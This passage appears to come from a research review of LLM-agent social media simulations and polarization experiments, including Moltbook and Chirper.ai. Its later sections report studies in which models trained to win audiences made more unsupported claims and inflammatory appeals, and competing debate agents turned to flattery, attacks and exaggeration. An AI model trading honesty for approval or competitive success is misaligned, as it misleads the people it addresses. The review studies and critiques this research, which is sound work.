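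### What live platforms add and lose

The main advantages of live platforms are their scale and duration. A slow change in whom agents follow could take months, far longer than the 40 rounds of the Tsinghua simulation. Live agents' prompts also don't contain a researcher's hypothesis. No one asks the agents each round whether they have been persuaded, or lists people they should love and hate in order to reproduce a survey.

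Moltbook agents still have instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which users specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Users can use these files to make an agent fiercely partisan. *Form Without Function* finds that changes to the platform's hard rules altered agents' behavior overnight, including how much they posted.

Some accounts may not be autonomous. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) notes that Moltbook doesn't exclude people or verify agents. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Many of these accounts never posted. Agents with the same owner may have similar instructions, so we can't treat them as independent cases.

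Human prompting is most of a problem for the most striking posts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to distinguish autonomous agents from those with human involvement. The viral content, including manifestos against humanity, came overwhelmingly from agents with strong signs of direct human prompting. A study that selected extreme posts and treated them as spontaneous would mostly measure human influence.

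Chirper.ai and Moltbook also lack control groups. The Amsterdam researchers could rerun their platform with follower counts hidden, but Chirper.ai and Moltbook have each run only once. Millions of posts help researchers describe what happened more precisely, but they don't show what would have happened under other rules. When a platform's rules change suddenly, researchers can partly make up for this by comparing behavior just before and after the change.

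### Signals that might act as rewards

Both platforms give agents feedback that could work as a reward, even if nobody trains the models on it. This feedback includes visible counts, which may or may not amount to competition.

| Platform | Possible rewards | How they could affect behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Chirper.ai | Likes, replies, views, followers, a list of trending posts | Agents may imitate posts that did well |
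| Moltbook | Upvotes, followers, karma (a running total of approval), a leaderboard, feed ranking | Agents may seek approval, or their owners may rewrite their instructions to gain it |
| Moltbook | Tokens that agents create by posting | Owners may profit from the volume of posts |

On Chirper.ai, agents that had posted toxic content received slightly more engagement overall than the others (0.2 standard deviations). Most of them (80%) received slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts than on their toxic ones, so they had little to gain from hostility.

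Feng and colleagues conclude that agents on Moltbook respond strongly to upvotes. About 60% of posts by agents with the most karma came after their most upvoted post, compared with about 35% for agents with less karma. Chance would produce much of this pattern. If an agent has n posts and each is equally likely to be the most upvoted, the expected share of posts after it is (n − 1)/(2n), which is close to 50% for prolific agents and 33% for an agent with three posts. Early posts also had longer to collect votes, which would push the share above 50% even if agents did not respond to upvotes.

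Feng and colleagues also found that 71% of agents moved further from their stated persona after their most upvoted post. But agents moved away from their personas over time anyway, and a surge in token-creating posts in February may have contributed. The Decoder reports that the other Moltbook study found no adaptation to upvotes beyond random noise. That study is the better test because it compared agents' behavior with what chance would produce.

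Even if upvotes influence agents, they may not push them toward extremism. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that agreeable content rises in the rankings and that agents drift toward seeking approval. Agents that learned from this feedback would become more pleasant to one another, which could bring opposed groups closer or make each group more comfortable with the views its members already share.

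## Interventions in simulation compared with experiments on people

Designed simulations have the control groups that Chirper.ai and Moltbook lack, but they test changes only on agents. Companies and regulators want to know how a change would affect people. Few studies have tried the same change on both, so most comparisons have to pair a simulation with a human experiment that resembles it. A simulation may get the direction of an effect right but its size badly wrong, and it may rank several changes correctly even if it gets the size of every effect wrong.

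### An early bridging feed

In *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, Törnberg, Bail and two colleagues used LLM agents to compare feed algorithms, about two years before the Amsterdam simulation. Their 500 agents ran on GPT-3.5 and had personas based on survey respondents who used Twitter. If a respondent never discussed politics on social media, the program described hobbies in the persona instead of politics. The simulation covered roughly one day in July 2020. Some agents chose a news story to share with a comment, and others then liked or commented on these posts.

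The researchers ran the simulation with three feeds. The first showed the posts with the most likes and comments from the 30 accounts an agent followed, which mostly shared its politics. The second did the same with posts from everyone. The third, a bridging feed, also drew on everyone's posts but ranked each by its likes from the party opposed to the author's, so a Republican's post could rise only if Democrats liked it.

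| Feed | Toxicity score | Comments across party lines | Likes across party lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts | 0.09 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Everyone, ranked by engagement | 0.13 | 15% | 11% |
| Bridging | 0.07 | 66.5% | 41% |

(The percentages are converted from the paper's E–I indices.)

When agents could see everyone's posts, they had more contact with the other party, but the tone got worse. They replied to posts that upset them, which pushed those posts higher in the feed. The bridging feed produced the most contact and the least toxicity. Its top posts were about subjects that cut across party lines, such as LGBTQ representation in country music.

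The result for likes follows partly from the rule, since the feed promotes posts with cross-party likes and the index then counts cross-party likes. Comments and toxicity are better evidence, though party size may also affect the result for comments. The sample had more Democrats than Republicans, and the feed ranks posts by the number of likes from the opposing party, so a Republican's post can collect more of them. If 60% of the partisan agents were Democrats and Republicans wrote all the top posts, agents who ignored party would make 60% of their comments across party lines, which is close to the 66.5% in the table.

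The results are also single figures with no measure of variation between runs. Only 30% of the agents liked or commented on anything. Törnberg, Bail and colleagues call the evidence tentative and planned to have people rate the conversations. They did not measure whether any agent's opinion changed.

The closest test on people is the University of Copenhagen's bridging feed, which increased agreement across party lines in some cases. This effect is in the same direction as the one in the simulation. Their sizes are hard to compare because agreement and commenting are different outcomes, but the effect on people seems less dramatic, since it appeared only in some cases.

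### News in 13,835 simulated feeds

Li and colleagues compared the effect of a feed change on agents with the effect of a similar change on people. They measured whether agents engaged more with news, not whether they became more polarized. The agents have a name, age, gender and level of education, but no party or ideology.

The 13,835 agents ran on GPT-4o-mini in OASIS, a framework for simulating social media with language models. At each of 20 steps, each agent received 40 real Twitter posts in a single prompt and chose which to like, comment on or repost, and which authors to follow. In the treatment groups, the program replaced some of these posts with news from outlets rated highly for quality.

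| Feed | News as a share of actions | News actions per step |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.1% | 0.027 |
| Two news posts added at random places | 7.6% | 0.227 |
| Four news posts added at random places | 12.0% | 0.363 |
| Two news posts added under celebrities' names | 15.0% | 0.347 |
| Two news posts added in first and third place | 40.8% | 1.618 |

The last result is by far the largest. Agents engaged with news about seven times as often when the same two posts were near the top of the feed. They seem to have responded mostly to position. In the unchanged feed, they engaged with 85% of ordinary posts in first place but only 0.7% of those in eleventh place or lower. News that happened to be in first place got about as much engagement as any other post there.

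People also attend more to the top of a feed, but probably for a different reason. They scroll and stop, whereas the model receives all 40 posts as one long text, and language models tend to give some parts of a long text more weight than others. Li and colleagues therefore warn against taking the size of this effect literally. They suggest separating a post's rank in the feed from its place in the prompt. The program could, for example, list the posts in random order and label each with its rank.

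The extra engagement in the celebrity result could come from either the celebrity's name or the verified label that the program added with it. Most of this engagement was reposts and follows, and an agent can follow an account only once.

### The check against YouTube users

For the human comparison, Li and colleagues used a 2024 experiment by Yu and colleagues, who nudged YouTube's recommendations toward news. The share of news among the videos people watched rose by 16.29 percentage points. Among the agents, two added posts raised the news share of actions by 6.55 points. But the YouTube users also saw a larger increase in news, so Li and colleagues divided each effect by its dose:

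efficiency = rise in news share of actions / rise in news share of the feed

| Group | Rise in the feed (points) | Rise in actions (points) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube users | 11.99 | 16.29 | 1.36 |
| Agents, two posts | 4.93 | 6.55 | 1.33 |
| Agents, four posts | 9.86 | 10.98 | 1.11 |

A program that picked posts at random would score 1 on this measure, because if news rises from 1% to 11% of the feed, it also rises from 1% to 11% of random choices. The figures look close, especially for two posts, but the agents with four extra posts were closer to random choice than to the YouTube users.

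The human figure also depends on how one calculates the dose. Yu and colleagues reported a difference of about 8.73 points in recommended news. Li and colleagues recalculated it from the public data as 11.99 points, using the same users and days as for the effect. This is sensible, but the original figure would give a human efficiency of 16.29/8.73, or 1.87, and the agents would fall well short of it. Also, watching a news video on YouTube can change what the site recommends next, so part of the human dose results from people's choices, whereas the agents' feeds were random at every step.

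The check supports the direction of the effect and, more loosely, its size, but it covers only the added posts. Li and colleagues know of no comparable human experiment for the celebrity names or for moving news to the top, so the 40.8% has no human benchmark.

### Moderators and wider feeds

Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026), in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, tested ways of reducing polarization among agents. At each step, one agent writes a post and all its followers update their opinions on a scale from −1 to +1. Each agent has a stubbornness score. Two of the networks were built from real Twitter and Reddit data. The researchers measured polarization as the variance of opinions, averaged over ten runs. In some runs, a few manipulators pushed others toward extreme views.

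One approach was to turn some agents into moderators. Neutral moderators always held an opinion of 0, while contrarian moderators took the most extreme opinion against whichever side was stronger among their neighbors. If the neighbors averaged +0.1, the contrarian posted at −1. Contrarians could therefore be much more extreme than their neighbors, which helps explain why they could increase polarization when there were no manipulators. In highly polarized networks with manipulators, they generally worked better than neutral moderators.

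The other approach was to change the platform for everyone. The changes included:

- showing agents random earlier posts from across the network
- adding neutral posts from outside it
- creating extra ties between strangers
- dropping about half of the messages from agents with opinions beyond ±0.5
- making every agent more active

Without manipulators, random earlier posts appeared to help more than neutral moderators did. With manipulators, raising agents' activity scores had a notable effect. Only one agent posts at each step, so this change divides the same number of posts more evenly. Suppose one agent has an activity score of 1 and nine others have 0.1. The active agent writes 1/1.9, or 53%, of the posts. If everyone's score rises by 0.3, up to a maximum of 1, the active agent's share falls to 1/4.6, or 22%.

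The changes reduced the effect of the manipulators, but polarization generally stayed higher than in the same network without them. A platform might still welcome a partial improvement. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues mostly describe trends in their graphs without stating how large the reductions were, so we can compare only the direction of the effect with results from people.

The benefit of showing agents random earlier posts is the result that most needs testing on people. In the experiments by Zou and colleagues, agents often moved toward neighbors they usually disagreed with. If agents are that easily influenced, a wider feed should bring their opinions closer, but people may read the same posts and keep their opinions.

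### Experiments on real feeds

The largest human tests took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, and their results appeared in 2023. In one, Guess and colleagues replaced consenting users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but the polarization of their political attitudes did not measurably change. In the Amsterdam simulation, a chronological feed also didn't reduce party sorting.

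In another trial, Nyhan and colleagues reduced the content that more than 23,000 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. The users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language. The change had no measurable effect on their feelings about the parties, the extremity of their views or their other political attitudes. Showing agents more content from the other side had similarly weak effects in the Amsterdam and Tsinghua simulations. The Facebook result fits less well with the study by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, in which random posts helped.

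A further trial removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. The paper's title states the result: *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions*. In Larooij and Törnberg's explanation of their network, reposts determine what agents see and whom they follow. The trial supports the part about what agents see, but it doesn't test whether reposts would shape a new network over time, because the participants already had friends and followed accounts.

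As Törnberg, Bail and colleagues point out, experiments like these three trials show how an algorithm affects individual users but miss its effects on the interactions between them. If one user in a thousand gets a chronological feed, politicians and journalists have no reason to write differently. A simulation can change the feed for everyone at once. So a null result in a trial doesn't rule out a larger effect from changing the whole platform, and the results of a trial and a simulation can differ even if the agents are realistic.

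Piccardi and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) did find an effect on people. They used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility toward the other party or support for antidemocratic actions. The extension moved these posts down for some participants and made them more prominent for others. Seeing fewer of them made people feel about 2 points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel colder.

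This is the X experiment that Scientific American reported. The effect is real but small for any one person. A participant who rated the other party 20 before the experiment would rate it about 22 afterward. Piccardi and colleagues compare the change with about three years of the trend in the United States, so it would be important if it lasted and spread to everyone, but a ten-day experiment is too short to show whether it would.

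The 2-point effect in the X experiment is also small compared with known errors in simulated partisans. Michailidis and colleagues found that agents with full personas exaggerated the warmth gap by 15 points, about seven times that effect. If this exaggeration makes the agents less responsive to a new feed than people are, a simulation could easily fail to show an effect that exists in people.

### People in a network of agents

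In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, Donkers and Ziegler (2025) had 122 people use a simulated platform. Each person had a private copy with 30 agents running on GPT-4o-mini. The topic was universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. The agents wrote and reacted to posts for ten rounds and stopped before the participant arrived. The participant then had ten minutes to read, react and post.

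In half of the conditions, the agents held extreme opinions and wrote in an emotional, confrontational style. In the other half, they were moderate and admitted uncertainty. Donkers and Ziegler also varied whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the recommended content favored basic income. Participants rated the discussions on scales from 1 to 5.

| Participants' rating | Polarized discussion | Moderate discussion |
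|---|---|---|
| Polarization | 4.46 | 3.35 |
| Emotionality | 3.58 | 2.44 |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 2.07 | 2.90 |
| Focus on group identity | 3.00 | 2.59 |

These differences are large, but they mainly show that people noticed what the researchers had told the agents to do. This is useful because it means language models can create a discussion that people recognize as polarized, though it tests the setting more than the setting's influence.

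The participants' own opinions did not change significantly (p = 0.065 for the effect of polarized discussions). The average shift against basic income was about 0.14 points larger after a polarized discussion, with an uncertainty of roughly 0.16 points either way based on the spread of the answers. The experiment therefore can't rule out either no effect or one as large as about 0.3 points. Most of the difference came from the group that saw a polarized discussion with mostly negative content, where the average fell by 0.41 points.

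Agents seem to change their minds more readily than people. In *Decoding Echo Chambers*, agents' beliefs moved by about one point over 30 simulated days. The spread of the human answers, on a scale of the same width, suggests that a typical participant moved by about a third of a point in either direction. But the human participants' exposure lasted only ten minutes, so this difference is weak evidence of how persuadable people would be over a month.

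People and agents differed more directly in how much they commented. During the preparatory rounds, agents averaged 5.47 comments each in the polarized discussion and 1.60 in the moderate one. The human participants commented less in the polarized discussion, averaging 0.28 comments compared with 0.77 in the moderate one. The agents' behavior came largely from a formula that made those with strong opinions more likely to react. The participants mostly held moderate views on basic income and may have been reluctant to join a fight. If real moderates withdraw from hostile discussions, a simulation that makes everyone take part will miss one way that people with extreme views come to dominate a platform.

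About 19% of the participants only read. (The engagement figures seem to cover about 137 people, based on 946 actions at an average of 6.91 each, so they probably include some who are missing from the other analyses.) Li and colleagues' analysis, by contrast, excluded agents that never acted. Silent users can still change their views, and a measure based only on likes and comments would miss any such change.

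### Direction and size side by side

| Change | Result with agents | Result with people |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Party sorting not reduced | No measurable change in polarized attitudes |
| Less like-minded or more opposing content | Weak effects in Amsterdam and Tsinghua; random posts helped on fixed networks | No measurable change in attitudes |
| Ranking by the tone or content of posts | Cross-party ties rose from 8% to 13% | About 2 points warmer toward the other party |
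| Ranking by approval from both sides | Far more comments across party lines, lower toxicity | More agreement in some cases |
| More news in the feed | Efficiency of 1.33 and 1.11 | Efficiency of 1.36, or 1.87 with the original dose |

The interventions mostly had effects in the same direction in simulations and in people. Only the last row allows a comparison of size, and it isn't about polarization. In the other rows, the agents' results concern ties, comments or a polarization score, while the human results concern attitudes, so we can't, for example, convert a five-point increase in cross-party ties into degrees of warmth.

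The first three rows also allow a crude test of whether simulations and experiments on people agree on which intervention works best. In the Amsterdam simulation, scoring posts by their content reduced party sorting more than chronological order or boosting the other party did. In experiments on people, reordering by content was the only one of the three changes that measurably affected attitudes. A random guess would pick the right intervention a third of the time, so this agreement is only mildly encouraging.

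When a simulation and a human trial agree that an intervention failed, the agreement is even weaker evidence. Most small changes to a feed probably have little effect on anyone's politics, so a simulation in which nothing worked would often match the human trials. The interventions can also fail for different reasons. The Amsterdam agents had fixed loyalties, whereas people may have kept their attitudes because a feed is only a small part of their political lives, or because three months is too short to change them.

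### The dispute over validation

In a review of 35 generative simulations, Larooij and Törnberg criticize the field for this kind of loose match. Their standard is operational validity, meaning that a model's output is accurate enough for its purpose. A simulation that tests a feed algorithm should reproduce how people react to each other's posts and how the algorithm responds. Many studies instead check whether the agents' text looks human, which matters little unless the algorithm ranks posts by their style.

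*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, the journal version of the review, reports that 15 of the 35 studies relied entirely on subjective judgments of realism, in some cases made by another language model. About half included an objective comparison with something outside the simulation, which the review counts as progress. The preprint, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, is harsher, saying that none of the studies ran the necessary tests of sensitivity to their settings and that most relied on a single run.

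Törnberg's own 2023 simulation doesn't fully meet the standard. He and his colleagues noted that the ordinary engagement feed was about as toxic as Twitter. But their bridging feed depends on which posts agents like from the other party, and the paper doesn't compare the agents' likes with real ones. Agents can differ from people in how they like posts. The review describes an experiment with OASIS, the framework that Li and colleagues later used, in which an early like or dislike influenced agents more than it did people. A feed that ranks posts by likes would enlarge that error, since early likes also make a post more visible.

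The review also raises the problem of data leakage. Language models are trained on a great deal of social science, so a simulated echo chamber may partly reflect what the model learned about echo chambers. A simulation that reproduces a published experiment is therefore less convincing, because the training data may have included the result, or at least the theory that predicted it.

The main reply is that simulations can be useful before they are accurate enough to replace people. *Position*, a 2025 paper defending the method, accepts that results so far have been limited and that few social scientists use it. The paper describes the remaining problems as five tractable challenges and recommends richer context in prompts and training on social science data. It argues that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies. Li and colleagues similarly argue for using them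 to choose which interventions to test in expensive trials on people.

A more modest use of simulation is to choose which interventions to test on people. This requires only that the simulation rank interventions better than chance. Suppose a team has ten ideas, two of which would work on people, and enough money for three trials. If it chooses at random, each good idea has a 30% chance of a trial, so the team will test 0.6 good ideas on average. An unreliable simulation could still double the number of successes if it raised that chance to 60%, because the team would then test an average of 1.2 good ideas.

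In the same example, an average of 0.8 of the two good ideas never reach a trial, so researchers don't discover that the simulation was wrong about them. A false alarm wastes one experiment, but that experiment reveals the error. The risk of missing good ideas is greatest when the agents are less flexible than people, as the Amsterdam partisans may be. Researchers could limit this risk by including in each round of human trials a few interventions that the simulation rated as useless.

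No study has yet shown that simulations rank interventions against polarization better than chance or better than experts would. Li and colleagues propose the right kind of test, in which researchers publish the simulation's predictions before running the experiment on people. This would also prevent data leakage, since the model can't have been trained on a result that doesn't exist yet. One prediction from their simulation that could be tested this way is that people will engage somewhat more with a news post if it appears under a celebrity's name.

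## What simulations without competition can show about competition

The strongest case that competition makes AI agents more extreme comes from an experiment without a social network. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models on the messages that won over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models got better at winning, but in most tests they also made more unsupported claims and used more inflammatory language. The title refers to this trade of honesty and safety for competitive success.

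### Training models to win an audience

In the experiment's three tasks, a model writes a sales pitch from an Amazon product description, a campaign speech from a congressional candidate's biography, or a social media post from a news article. It writes two versions each time, and 20 audience members simulated by GPT-4o-mini choose the one they prefer. Their personas come from a dataset of character descriptions. The paper's examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

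El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the version most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. In text feedback, the model also learns to predict what the audience members thought of the two versions. Each task used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

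GPT-4o then checked the test messages for five problems. The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain in win rate is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and problem | Qwen: gain in win rate | Qwen: messages flagged | Llama: gain in win rate | Llama: messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.5 | 0.9% to 1.3% | 5.9 | 2.3% to 2.6% |
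| Elections: populist language | 3.0 | 26.7% to 29.9% | 4.9 | 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | 3.0 | 5.7% to 7.2% | 4.9 | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 7.5 | 1.7% to 4.8% | 2.4 | 7.8% to 5.5% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 7.5 | 1.6% to 1.9% | 2.4 | 1.0% to 1.4% |

The most striking figure in the abstract, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is for Qwen, whose flagged posts rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by 28.9%. The abstract's election figures also come from different models. The 4.9% gain in votes is Llama's, but the increases reported with it, 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist language, are from a version of Qwen that gained only 2.4 points.

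The definitions are also broad. A message counts as disinformation if it contains any number that is not in the source text, even a correct one. It counts as populist if it uses charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken." Populist language is the closest of the five problems to political extremism. In one example, the untrained model's message described a candidate as a defender of the Constitution, while the trained models' messages had the candidate oppose "the radical progressive left's assault" on it.

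The paper includes a partial replication with a second audience, whose members were defined only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. Populist language increased for both models, both training methods and both audiences. But with the second audience, disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. No independent replication seems to have appeared. El and Zou also asked people to choose between pairs of sales pitches, and people preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 56.2% of 925 choices, so the skill the model learned works on people too, at least in sales.

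### What the untrained model can't show

El and Zou compare each trained model with the same model before training. But the untrained model was already prompted to compete. For social media, it was told to write a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts." The comparison therefore shows the effect of learning from winning messages, not the effect of introducing competition.

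Part of the change could come from fine-tuning itself. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's win rate in sales rose by less than 0.1 points, but its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, or from about 9 pitches to 15. Numbers this small could also be noise. Training the model on a randomly chosen version from each pair would be a useful control.

El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between winning and misbehavior in eight of ten cases. Each correlation is calculated from at most three points, the untrained model and its two trained versions. If both trained versions win more and misbehave more than the untrained one, the correlation will nearly always be positive, so it adds little to the results already in the table.

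In training, the model also competes only against another of its own drafts. It could have learned much the same lessons without a rival if audience members had rated one message at a time. The results may therefore reflect training for approval more than competition. This matters for policy because a company without competitors could cause the same harm by training its model on likes.

### Three versions of the claim

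The claim that competition causes extremism could mean that competition is necessary for extremism, that it is sufficient, or that it adds to whatever extremism would occur anyway.

The simulations without competitive rewards are good evidence that a population can become extreme without competition. The best evidence is the fixed-network simulation by Wang and colleagues, in which agents without a party or a popularity ranking became more extreme by reading their neighbors' opinions. Sarangi and colleagues found the same increase in all eight versions they compared. The Tsinghua agents also moved away from the middle. The Amsterdam network is weaker evidence because its agents started with strong party loyalties and couldn't change their views.

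Language models learned from competitive human text, and we can't remove the traces of that competition, so division among them might still depend on it. But the simple learners simulated by Caticha and colleagues formed two hostile camps without ever having read human text, and Schelling's agents separated without any text or rewards. Competition is therefore not necessary for division in general.

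Simulations without competition can't test whether competition always produces extremism. El and Zou's results count against that claim, since Llama got better at winning on social media while its disinformation fell. Whether competition usually makes agents more extreme is still an open question.

The claim that competition adds to extremism is the most plausible and the closest to what El and Zou argue. Testing it requires a difference:

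effect of competition = outcome with competition − outcome without it

A simulation without competition provides only the baseline for measuring competition's effect. A high baseline can make that effect hard to detect, even if it exists. In the Amsterdam network, 92% of ties were already within a party, so competition could have raised that share by at most eight percentage points. An effect in either direction would be easier to detect in a population that stays moderately mixed without competition.

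The two kinds of research also measure different outcomes. El and Zou measure what models write. Their simulated voters choose between two speeches, but the study doesn't record whether the voters' opinions or contacts change. Most of the simulations without competition measure ties and stated views. A network can be almost completely divided while its users write politely, and a candidate can give an inflammatory speech without changing anyone's mind, so we can't directly compare the Amsterdam E–I index with a rate of populist language. Researchers could make the results more comparable by running El and Zou's check for populist language on posts from the Amsterdam platform.

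### Rivalry without a reward

Some of the simulations contain features that resemble competition, even though no agent earns anything by winning. The table compares them with *Moloch's Bargain*.

| Simulation | Fixed | Free to change | Political views at the start | What resembles rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, base model | Personas and feed rule | Follows and reposts | Party, ideology, and people to love and hate | Repost-weighted feed, visible counts |
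| Amsterdam, chronological | Personas and feed rule | Follows and reposts | Same as the base model | Visible counts |
| Tsinghua | Issue and rules of conversation | Opinions and contacts | A position on one issue | Instructions to persuade |
| Fixed networks (Wang and colleagues) | Network and personality traits | Opinions | A belief about one issue | Little or nothing |
| Opinion game based on Reddit | Original opinions and linking rule | Opinions and ties | A stance taken from a real comment | Little or nothing |
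| *Moloch's Bargain* | Tasks and audience | The model that writes the messages | Politics in the candidates' biographies | Training on the winning messages |

On the platform built by Larooij and Törnberg, popularity determines which posts others see, whereas in *Moloch's Bargain* it changes the author.

Piao and colleagues instruct their agents to persuade, which is more likely to affect what the agents write. The prompt for writing a post in *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) goes further. It says that the agent doesn't need to be polite or balanced, and adds "Do not argue both sides," so one-sided posts from these agents are not evidence that one-sidedness arises on its own.

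The fixed-network agents became more extreme without these features, so the claim that competition is necessary still fails. But the features do affect how we should use the other simulations as baselines. If the agents in a no-competition condition are already trying hard to persuade each other, adding a reward for persuasion may change little, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that competition is harmless.

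### Whether the chronological feed is a cleaner baseline

The chronological version of the Amsterdam platform seems like a natural baseline, because popular posts lose their advantage in reaching strangers and the party sorting remains.

But agents still see the follower and repost counts and have the same personas, so this version removes some of the rivalry but not the main source of the division. A version with a chronological feed, hidden counts and personas without the love-and-hate lines would be a cleaner test than any that Larooij and Törnberg ran.

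Competition could seem to increase or reduce partisan amplification depending on which feed is the baseline, because amplification was stronger under the chronological feed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correlation between partisanship and followers is 0.11 with the repost-weighted feed and 0.20 with the chronological one. If a third simulation with competing agents produced 0.15, competition would seem to increase amplification compared with the repost-weighted feed and reduce it compared with the chronological feed.

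Real competition for attention usually takes place on platforms that rank posts by popularity, where a reward might work differently. The chronological version is still the better baseline for comparing existing studies of party sorting. In a new experiment, using the same feed with and without the reward matters more than which feed is used, though ideally researchers would test both.

### Experiments that add competitors

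*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) comes close to comparing the same debate with and without competition. Four agents, each running on a different leading model of the time, worked on the same task over several rounds. In the standard debate, they simply discussed it. In the competitive version, the prompt described a zero-sum game with one winner, in which the loser would "be removed from the platform." Another language model scored the answers for flattery, inflammatory tone, personal attacks and exaggerated claims by the agents about themselves.

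| Task | Score in the standard debate | Score with competition |
|---|---|---|
| Factual search questions | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Open research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 |

On persuasive essays, the score for factual accuracy also fell from 0.50 to 0.26. This is better evidence about competition than *Moloch's Bargain* provides, because the same models performed the same tasks with and without competition. But the prompt adds both rivalry and a threat of removal, and the models may have been acting out a dramatic scenario. The agents had no assigned political views or network, so the result concerns their language, not polarization.

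The effect also depended on what seemed likely to win. When a judge commented on the correctness, clarity and originality of the proposals after each round, the score on persuasive essays fell from 1.18 to 0.71, although the agents were still competing. Rewards for attention could work similarly. Hashemi and Macy found that most toxic agents on Chirper.ai got slightly more engagement with their non-toxic posts, but the other 20% got far more when they were toxic. A reward for engagement would push the first group towards non-toxic posts and the second towards toxic ones.

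In *Competing LLM Agents in a Non-Cooperative Game of Opinion Polarisation*, Qasmi, Naseem and Nasim (2025) had two LLM agents compete over the opinions of 50 simulated people who followed a numerical rule. One agent spread misinformation and the other debunked it. After each round, each agent learned what percentage of followers it had gained or lost. Polarization rose, especially when more distant opinions could influence people.

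This can't show that competition caused the increase, because Qasmi and colleagues had no condition without it. The rule for updating opinions is another problem. As printed, it is:

new opinion of m = opinion of m + μ × (opinion of m − opinion of n)

Here n is a neighbor of m, and μ is both the step size and the largest distance at which they influence each other. If m is at 0.2, n is at 0 and μ is 0.3, m moves to 0.26, away from n. In the usual bounded-confidence model, the subtraction is reversed and m would move to 0.14. The printed formula may be a typing error. But if the program used it, people would have moved apart even without competing messages, and a larger μ would have made this worse.

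*Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026), a later study with one of the same researchers, uses LLM agents as the population and includes the missing baseline. It simulated 30 agents that each read the opinions of four others and rewrote their own. In some runs, one campaign agent argued for a claim, such as that remote work reduces productivity. In others, an opposing agent argued against it, or both campaigned at once. Each campaign could deliver 250 messages over 25 rounds, and eight rounds without messages followed. For each topic, the researchers compared these runs with runs that had the same networks, personas and starting attitudes but no campaigns.

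Even without campaigns, the variance of opinions fell by 29% to 45% on all eight topics. It fell further with one or two campaigns. Nasim and Fay explain that a campaign gives many agents the same argument and has the greatest effect on those who disagree with it most, which brings opinions closer together. In networks that began with two opposed communities, campaigns mainly reduced the gap between the communities.

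This fall in polarization is the best evidence so far against the idea that competition for influence always polarizes its targets, at least when the targets are LLM agents. But the campaign agents had opposing instructions and no reward, and they never learned whether they were winning. They also didn't always follow their instructions. On the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, the agent assigned to support the claim argued against it in 97% of its messages. These departures from instructions can't explain the whole result, because polarization also fell on the contested topics, where both sides mostly argued as instructed. A population that already tends to agree may also be unusually hard for competition to divide.

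The study gives another reason to distrust results from populations of numerical agents. When both campaigns sent their messages late, the supporting side gained only 0.03 points on the opinion scale, compared with 0.15 when it sent them early and its opponent sent them late. But among numerical agents that received messages at the same times, sending late was the best choice for both sides. So competition can work differently when the audience reads and interprets arguments.

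The opinion game by Jiang and colleagues has no competing agents, but it provides a measure that would be useful for studying competition. They add up each agent's disagreement with its neighbors and its distance from its original opinion, then divide the total by the lowest total possible on the same network. This ratio, called the price of anarchy, was about five times as high for LLM agents as for rule-based agents, although the LLM agents were less polarized. About half of the gap arose because agents had been pulled away from their original opinions. Lower polarization can therefore mean that agents gave up their views, which variance alone would not show.

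### An experiment that would isolate competition

A direct test would use the same agents, network, feed and measures in every condition and change only the reward. It would also need a condition in which agents don't interact, because a language model's answers can drift when it states an opinion repeatedly. Another condition would reward agents for the total number of likes the group receives. This shared reward gives them a reason to seek approval but no reason to beat one another, so it separates approval-seeking from competition as explanations of El and Zou's results.

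The numbers in this example are invented. The variance of opinions is 0.30 at the start of every run.

| Condition | Final variance of opinions | Ties within a party | Posts with populist language |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 0.34 | – | 20% |
| Interaction, no reward | 0.42 | 70% | 24% |
| Interaction, shared reward | 0.43 | 71% | 31% |
| Interaction, competitive reward | 0.45 | 71% | 36% |

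A researcher who had only the last condition would see the variance rise from 0.30 to 0.45 and might attribute the whole increase to competition. The other conditions show that drift accounts for 0.04 of the increase, interaction for 0.08 and seeking approval for 0.01, which leaves only 0.02 for competition. Competition has a larger effect on language, raising the share of populist posts by five percentage points, while the shared reward raises it by seven. In this example, competition makes agents write more aggressively but barely changes their opinions or whom they follow. *The Hunger Game Debate* and the study by Nasim and Fay are consistent with this pattern, though neither measured all of these outcomes.

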